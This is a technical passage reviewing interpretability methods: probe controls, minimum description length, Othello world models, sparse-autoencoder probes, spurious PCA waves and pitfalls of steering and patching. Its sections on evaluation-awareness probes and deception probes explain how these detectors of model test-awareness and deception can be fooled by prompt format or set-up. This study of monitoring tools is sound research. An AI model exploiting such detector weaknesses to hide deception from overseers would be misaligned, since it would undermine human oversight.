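Another comparison keeps the real labels but uses an untrained model. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on recurrent networks with random weights. These probes were only 3 percentage points less accurate than those on the best trained model at predicting parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate on a finer set of grammatical tags.

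When the probes were trained on only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained networks fell below every trained model and below a rule that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suggest that an untrained network passes on the identity of nearby words, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Their finding that probes predicted neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from trained ones supports this explanation.

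These results make accuracy look like the wrong measure, since it ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, and so on. The total is

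L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one it predicts with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A rule that the probe can learn from a few examples therefore makes all the later labels cheap.

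On ELMo's input vectors, which contain no context, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the next layer up, it was 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Description length also distinguished trained from random weights more clearly than accuracy did. In a separate test on parts of speech, trained ELMo had an accuracy of 97.8% and a description length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits when the weights above the input vectors were random.

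### What would a perfect probe measure?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against searching for a suitably weak probe at all. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either. A perfect probe would therefore do equally well on the activations and on the raw text, and its score would measure a property of the language, not the model. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different activations.

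To test how much context adds, they also compared probes on BERT, which uses context, with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. The BERT probes reduced it to 0.23 bits and the fastText probes to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. A probe for parts of speech can therefore score well mostly by identifying the word.

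The argument is correct about information, but researchers usually want to know what a model has worked out. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" is worth studying, and ask for a proper definition. Description length is one candidate. The same question arises for causal methods. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn that looser mappings between a network and a computation may allow too many claims about what the network represents.

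### What researchers have kept

The models in these debates are long outdated, but researchers still use the comparisons. Barez and colleagues include control tasks and selectivity in their 2026 survey. The best recent controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could succeed by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

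Other common controls rule out less than they seem to:

- **Shuffled labels.** In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes with three possible labels had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91, which fell to about 0.33 after shuffling. But if the test examples are new, no probe can predict labels assigned to them at random, so a probe that relied only on wording would fail in the same way. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to pass because words recur with the same random tag.
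- **Random directions.** *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions have an AUROC of about 0.5 in six models, compared with at least 0.7 for trained probes. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so the average over random directions would be 0.5 anyway. Only the narrow spread of the scores is informative, and it doesn't show which difference between the texts the trained probe uses.
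- **Random weights.** *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that four kinds of truth probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.0 on the trained model. This is good evidence that the probes didn't create the truth direction by themselves. But training also teaches a model which words usually go together, and the probe could be reading that.

A text-only baseline shows how well wording alone predicts the label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares its probe with a word-frequency classifier, which did significantly worse.

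Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, develops this into a scale. The floor is the score that simple inputs can achieve without the model, and the ceiling is the score that all the available input can achieve. The useful figure is

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one test, small transformers combined the results of simulated scientific studies and had to infer how much the true effects varied. When the data became noisier, a probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's R² was therefore 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the model's representation got worse.

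Garg also revisited four influential claims that language models represent geography, Othello boards, truth and their users' demographics. Some held up against a floor computed from the text, but the text largely explained others. For real models the ceiling is only an estimate, and setting it too low makes a probe look better than it is.

### Awareness of evaluation or of exam format?

A recent example of a misleading probe is one meant to detect whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers often train this kind of probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates format from purpose with two sets of prompts. One consists of chat messages that another model rewrote as exam-style questions, and the other consists of evaluation prompts that look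 like chat, taken from the opening lines of dialogues in the MuTual benchmark. The table shows how often linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended label | Trained on benchmarks and chat only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
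| Chat messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as exam questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responds almost entirely to exam format. It classified almost none of the chat messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone, so it isn't detecting formal language. Controls with shuffled labels or random directions would not have exposed the problem, because the two sets of prompts really do differ in format.

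Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for this is weaker. The probe's training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. Its perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test. It also classified none of the prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. A convincing test would use prompts with matched formats from collections not used in training.

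Deception probes are also sensitive to their set-up. Across 2,000 probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the design of the system prompt, more than to the training data or the choice of layer. Probes matched to a particular type of deception could do considerably better than a single general probe, which suggests that "deceptive" may cover several things that models represent differently.

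### Othello and the wrong labels

A poor choice of labels can also hide something the model represents. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on move lists from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. The model was not given the rules or a picture of the board, but after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

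To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. When the researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match that board. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear way.

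In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for each square to "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. They did this because the model has to predict moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. They compared the following probes on the same model.

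| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common state of each square at that point in the game) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the "not good" example. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("yours"), and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. If the model stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t. The nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, so its accuracy on black and white depends partly on computation in the probe itself. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move would have succeeded with either set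 of labels, because black discs are always "mine" in those positions.

This also explains the linear probe's 75% accuracy. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right on 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. The linear probe seems to have recovered which squares had discs, but almost nothing about their colour.

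Interventions support the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added a probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear representation, with accuracy up to 99.5%.

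The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was already 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer tested, perhaps because knowing who played on each square is often enough to predict who holds it now, even without following the flips. The rise from 90.9% to 99.6% is therefore more informative about whether the model tracks the game than the 99.6% alone, not all of which reflects that tracking. The random-weight baseline for this probe is not a useful comparison, because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is below the 61.8% that is possible without looking at the activations. Late in the game, the model often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the full board, so it doesn't always depend on a complete board representation.

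If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes to keep selectivity high, they might have concluded that the model did not represent the board. When a probe fails, researchers should therefore try labels that suit the model's task before concluding that the information is missing. But trying many sets of labels makes it more likely that one will work by chance, so the set that works needs a separate test, like the interventions here.

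### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder are close to the concepts a model uses, they should be good inputs for a probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with two labels each, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They trained linear probes on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two labels, usually 16 or 128 latents. They compared these probes with methods that used the model's original activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

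Kantamneni and colleagues mainly compared two toolkits, one with SAE probes and one without, because a researcher can choose a different method for each dataset. For each dataset, they chose the best method in each toolkit on validation data and then measured its AUROC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was the best choice on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help on average when examples were scarce or when one label was much rarer than the other. The researchers also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression when some training labels were deliberately wrong, or when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, and again found no advantage.

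A latent's label can mislead. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. The latent depended on the English words rather than the concept its label suggested.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may be due to a weak baseline. The Anthropic researchers took the highest value anywhere in the text of each latent for the SAE probes, and of each entry of the original activations for the baseline. This is a sensible summary of latents but a poor one of activation entries, which seldom mean much individually. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the SAE probes access to the whole text, those probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to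 8.7% when the baseline could also combine information from the whole text, using learned attention weights.

This is strong evidence against using current SAEs as a routine replacement for ordinary probes, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the model's features. As the paper acknowledges, even a perfect list of features might give only a small advantage, because logistic regression can find any direction given enough examples. The results with few examples are more informative, since a good list of features should help most there.

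## Which patterns does PCA produce from data that lack them?

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels, so it avoids the errors that a poor choice of labels caused in the linear probes on Othello. But it always returns the axes along which the data vary most. When activations change gradually, their positions along those axes form waves, and plotting two of the axes against each other gives a smooth curve with turning points, even if the data are random numbers.

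PCA starts from the covariance matrix,

C = average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ,

where h̄ is the average activation. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share. For the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the variance is 4 along one diagonal and 1 along the other, so the components explain 80% and 20%.

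A PCA plot can also be computed from the dot products between the centred data points. These dot products depend only on the distances between the points, so two datasets with the same distances produce the same plot, whatever process generated them.

### Waves from a random walk

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a new random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out the principal components of a random walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

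In such a space, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is about the number of steps the two positions share, which is the smaller of s and t. The table of dot products is therefore nearly the same for every random walk, and so are the components.

It is easier to find the eigenvectors from the inverse of this table. Except at the ends, the inverse doubles each entry of a list and subtracts the two neighbouring entries. Applied to a wave, this gives

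2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt).

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. After centring, the waves that fit a walk of n steps have ω = πk/n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which means that component k goes through k half-cycles between the start and the end. Its variance is proportional to 1/(2(1 − cos ω)), or about n²/(π²k²) in a long walk. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the share of component k is

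6/(π²k²).

The first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, not only a normal one, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps.

If we ignore scale and call the first component x = cos θ, the second is cos 2θ = 2x² − 1, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The third is cos 3θ = 4x³ − 3x, so plotting it against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Figures traced by two waves in this way are called Lissajous curves, and PCA produces them here even though nothing in the walk itself oscillates.

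*The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, shows that random walks look more directed under PCA as the number of dimensions grows. Plotted on its first two principal components, a five-dimensional walk looks random, but a 100-dimensional walk appears to follow a directed path. The researcher had once seen similar curves from a sampling algorithm and concluded that the algorithm must be biased in a hidden direction.

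Principal components can explain a large share of the variance and still be spurious. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few components explain nearly all the variation in high-dimensional drifting data with no common factors. Using the standard statistical criteria for counting factors on such data also gives a count of a few instead of zero.

### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

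Data with an underlying order can produce these curves without being a random walk. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, applied multidimensional scaling to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. This method places points so that the distances between them match a given table of distances as closely as possible. The members fell on two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

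One model of legislative voting puts the legislators on a line from left to right and gives each bill a random cut-off point, with legislators on one side voting yes and those on the other voting no. Passing a cut-off changes the vote on that bill alone, much as each step of a random walk moves in a new direction. In both cases, the squared distance between two points is proportional to how far apart they are in the sequence, so PCA gives the same waves. The order along the curve matches the legislators' left-to-right order, but the second axis is not a second political dimension.

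Diaconis and colleagues proved their result for cases where researchers can measure only short distances reliably. They replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off when d is large. If they had used the exact distances along the line, multidimensional scaling would have recovered the straight line. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists had found horseshoes in their data decades earlier, and ecologists have standard methods for removing them.

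*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) describes a similar problem in neuroscientists' recordings of brain activity. A commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that PCA produces wave-shaped components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are slightly shifted relative to one another.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts do this. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump of activity, z(t), but neuron i responds early by a small amount τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

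z(t) + τᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bump. The first component has the shape of the bump and the second has the shape of its slope, which is positive and then negative. The second component looks like an oscillation, although each neuron responded only once. Activations could show the same pattern across layers if some of their entries change slightly earlier in the network than others.

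### Curves over training

According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a 2016 workshop paper applied PCA to a neural network's weights at successive points in training and found oscillations and Lissajous curves that were hard to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared such curves with random walks, using the image classifier ResNet-50. In the middle of training, the network's curves strongly resembled those of a random walk, so we can't learn about training from the curves alone. The main difference was that the first component had more variance than a random walk would give it, which suggests that the weights also drifted steadily in one direction.

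*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers on varying numbers of regression tasks and applied PCA to their outputs at 2,203 points in training. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first approached a general method and then turned towards one specialised to the training tasks. The paper warns that random walks also show turning points under PCA, and treats this one as meaningful only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks.

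That loss reached its minimum after 9,200 training steps with 64 tasks and after 34,400 steps with 512 tasks, and the second component turned at about the same time in each case. Random drift alone doesn't explain why the two coincide. However, the curves looked fairly different when the researchers used evenly spaced points in training instead of concentrating them near the start, so their exact shape deserves little weight. A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing every such curve, since turning points can line up with real stages of development.

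Subtracting the average before PCA can affect how dominant one direction appears. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) uses uncentred PCA, which skips this step, and finds that one direction dominates the movement of a transformer's weights away from their starting values. For a long random walk, leaving the average in raises the first component's share from 61% to 8/π², or about 81%. A dominant direction in uncentred PCA is therefore weak evidence of steady drift unless its share is well above 81%.

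### Curves over layers and tokens

The residual stream is a running total of what the layers add, so a random walk is a natural comparison. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers added an unrelated vector of the same length. In PCA on the 33 successive activations, the first two components would still explain about 61% and 15% of the variance. The first would change steadily with depth, and the second would reach an extreme in the middle and then return. The middle layers would seem special, although every layer does the same kind of thing.

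*The purposeful drunkard* reports that researchers have interpreted plots like this as showing one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks partway through. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, but this only stretches parts of the curve. Showing that the middle layers form a separate stage therefore takes other evidence.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) uses PCA to plot activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it measures rotation in the full activation space. A misleading projection therefore can't produce the measurements, although this isn't a random-walk control.

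Across token positions, the risk of spurious waves depends on how long information stays in the activation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks that lose a fraction α of their current position at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to an ordinary random walk's when α was 0.0001, and unrecognisable when it was 0.1. Information that changes slowly over a passage, such as its topic, should therefore be more likely to produce these waves than the current word's part of speech.

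### Months, years and numbers

Many language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other in text. Their theory is about simple word embeddings, which give each word one vector. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of these vectors come from a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately

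log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs.

If the table's entry for two months depends only on the time between them, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The table's eigenvectors are then waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year. They come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and variance, and plotting the first pair gives a circle.

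Years don't wrap around, so their principal components have different frequencies and form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two years falls with the gap Δ between them roughly as exp(−Δ/σ), where a larger σ means a slower fall. When σ is large, the squared distance between two years is nearly proportional to the gap, as it is in a random walk. A PCA plot of a language model's representations of 300 years can therefore look much like one of a 300-step random walk.

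A closed circle contains more information than an open curve, because an ordinary random walk doesn't return to its starting point. But a walk forced to return would also give a circle, with about 30% of the variance on each of the first two components. The circle of months shows that, in the model's representation, neighbouring months are similar and December is close to January. It doesn't show that the model calculates with the circle, because simple word embeddings have the same circle and don't calculate anything.

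Karkada and colleagues provide the smoothness control that such plots need by predicting the shape from the distances between words alone. Their predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. In word embeddings of moderate dimension, the circle remained even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

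The later waves may be more than noise, since a linear probe recovered the year more precisely as the researchers gave it more of the higher-frequency components. They also cite earlier work in which a language model used a rippled curve of this kind to count up and down.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and explains, for example, why language models arrange objects in the night sky on a sphere. This makes it more likely that other striking shapes in language models also come from the statistics of text.

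### A few large entries can dominate

PCA can also mislead when a few entries of the activation vary much more than the others. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues found in *LLM.int8()* (2022) that some entries in large language models reach up to 20 times the size of the others. Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated entries has a standard deviation of 20 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. That entry accounts for 400/(400 + 767), or 34%, of the variance. The first component points almost exactly along it, so whatever the entry tracks will look like the main thing the model represents.

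Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied the effect of such entries on cosine similarity in *All Bark and No Bite*. In models such as GPT-2 and BERT, one to three entries often dominated the similarities, but they were not the ones that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Standardising each entry, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, made the similarities more informative.

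Standardising also works for PCA in the example, where it would reduce the large entry's share of the variance from 34% to 1/768. But standardising changes the coordinates, and shares of variance depend on the coordinates. It can also magnify entries that barely vary and contain mostly noise. Researchers should therefore report results with and without standardising, at least when a finding depends on the order of the components.

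### Keeping only the top components

One way to check whether the top components matter is to remove all the others and see whether the model still works. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues did this in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) with networks that predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Relatively few components were enough to recover most of the performance. They argue that the networks would have performed much worse if those components were meaningless.

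This shows that the top components contain the information the network needs, but not that each one has its own meaning. The waves from a smooth sequence could pass the same test, because a few of them are enough to show roughly where each item falls.

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar data but not on other data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations using clustering or singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on new kinds of data, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases only the original handled the new data correctly, while in others the simplified version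 did better.

Suppose one entry of the activation is zero unless brackets are nested more than ten deep. If the training data never go that deep, the entry has no variance and PCA discards it. A simplified model that keeps only the top components then matches the original until the first sequence with eleven levels. A test of whether the top components are enough should therefore include data unlike the data used to find them.

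### Shapes that held up

The second argument by Kitouni and colleagues is stronger. In phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The first components of the nuclear network's vectors for proton numbers didn't fit this pattern, because they also separated even numbers from odd ones. In a random walk of 118 positions, one for each number of protons, the component that alternates at every step would explain only about 0.01% of the variance. The even-odd split also makes physical sense, since the standard formula for a nucleus's binding energy has a term for whether its protons and neutrons can pair up.

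The vectors also formed a helix. The researchers fitted a mathematical helix to it, changed the helix's dimensions and observed how the network's predictions changed. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in them. The researchers fitted only the part of the plot that looked most like a helix, which makes a helix seem a better description of the vectors than it is. But the changes in the predictions show, as a plot alone could not, that the network uses these directions.

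Circles in networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, have similar support. These networks receive each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the form of the input makes 7 resemble 8. Kitouni and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fed points from across the plane of the first two components back into the network. The plane divided into slices, each with its own answer. The network averages the vectors of the two numbers and gives the answer for the slice where the average falls. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie towards 2.

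The circle of weekdays in large language models passed a similar test. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, the answer tended to change to match. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. We would have little reason to expect such regularity between the days if the model only needed seven distinct points. These experiments are good evidence that the models use the circle to calculate, even if the statistics of text explain why it forms.

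## Can an intervention rule out an artifact of the readout?

The weekday experiments showed that models use the circle, which a plot alone could not have established. But researchers still have to choose which direction to change. They often take it from a readout or search for the one with the largest effect. The intervention may then succeed because of how they chose the direction.

### Ways to change an activation

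For a direction d of length 1, the three common interventions replace the activation h as follows:

- steering: h + αd
- ablation: h − (d · h)d
- patching along d: h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base)d

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction d to the activation h, and ablation removes the component of h along d. For patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, the base and the source, and replace the base activation's value along d with the source's. They can also patch the whole activation, replacing h_base with h_source.

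In the toy vocabulary, the activation (2, 1) reads out as *cat*. Steering it by 3 along (0, 1) gives (2, 4), and ablating (1, 0) from the original activation gives (0, 1). Both change the readout to *dog*.

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, uses steering because probes often find features that have no effect on the output. It adds the average difference in activations between two classes of image, then checks whether the model's caption describes the new class. If later layers don't use a direction, steering or ablating along it won't change the output. Interventions are therefore good at exposing this kind of probe artifact, though they can mislead in other ways.

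### Steering towards a word

The residual stream carries a steering vector to the last layer even if no layer in between responds to it. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding αd changes the score of a token with the row w by

α(w · d).

If d is the row for "dog", scaled to length 1, the score for "dog" rises by α times the row's original length. The model will then output "dog" more often, whether or not it uses that direction to represent dogs.

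This direct effect can account for much of what steering does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) steered models towards a target answer and measured the change in the answer token's probability. It found that the change depended on the product of the steering vector and the unembedding matrix. Steering had no effect when a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the output in this way. But this measure favours vectors that raise that token's probability directly, so a vector that changed the model's reasoning in some other way could score badly.

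One check is to apply the logit lens to the steering vector. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) did this with vectors that make a reasoning model backtrack, or reconsider what it has written. Vectors from later layers directly raised the scores of words associated with backtracking. A vector from layer 10 did not, yet it was better at making the model backtrack. The paper concludes that this vector captures something more abstract than the words.

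The result rules out a direct boost to those words, but later layers could still convert the vector into something that boosts them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Some of its vectors for steering refusal were unreadable with the logit lens, but the lens gave meaningful words when applied to what certain attention heads would write in response to the same vectors.

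Researchers can also remove the direct effect by subtracting αd from the final activation, just before the model computes its scores. The subtraction is exact only if they keep the normalisation's scaling factor fixed. Suppose the two entries of an activation are the scores for *dog* and *bark*, and a later layer adds half of the first entry to the second. Steering by 4 towards *dog* raises the *dog* score by 4 and the *bark* score by 2. The subtraction removes the increase for *dog* but leaves the increase for *bark*, which shows that a later layer responded to the direction.

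This isn't enough for the Jacobian lens, whose directions already account for effects through later layers. The better test is whether the intervention changes an answer that doesn't contain the word, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant".

### An effect from two unrelated directions

Patching seems safer than steering because it only uses values that the model computed on real inputs. Many researchers find a direction to patch with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction that best produces the intended change in the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as patching after a change of basis, with single-neuron patching as the special case where the basis stays the same. DAS therefore chooses its readout basis by causal effect, which seems to guarantee that the model uses the direction DAS finds.

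*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change a model's output as if a concept had changed, even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace to compute the output. Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (a, b). The entry a is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The output equals b, which is 0 on every input. If we patch from an input with the concept into one without it, the source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0).

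| What we patch | Base activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

Along (1, 1)/√2, the source has the value 1/√2 and the base has 0. Patching adds 1/√2 times the direction, or (0.5, 0.5), to the base, so the difference in a changes b. The output now depends on the concept, although it never does when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a "causally disconnected" and one like b "dormant".

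They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. Earlier researchers had worked out much of how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that information to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

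Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name's position in that block's 3,072 hidden units. The block's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected. For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8, where they counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads don't use it to compute where to attend. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with the share of predictions that switched to the wrong name in brackets. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

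| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

When they removed a part that can't affect the output by itself, as in the two-entry example, most of the effect vanished in the feed-forward block, but it barely changed in the residual stream. After replacing the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require the block to have learned anything about names.

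Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feed-forward block that lies between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, because all information from earlier layers passes through it, and checking the result by other means. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and looks for subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than choosing them by their patching effect.

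### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the effect exists but object to calling it an illusion. They argue that activations on real inputs will usually vary partly in directions the next layer ignores. A faithful direction will therefore often have a disconnected part too, and removing that part is a poor test.

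Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so its output equals x. The natural description is that the third entry carries the input. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the direction that everyone considers correct.

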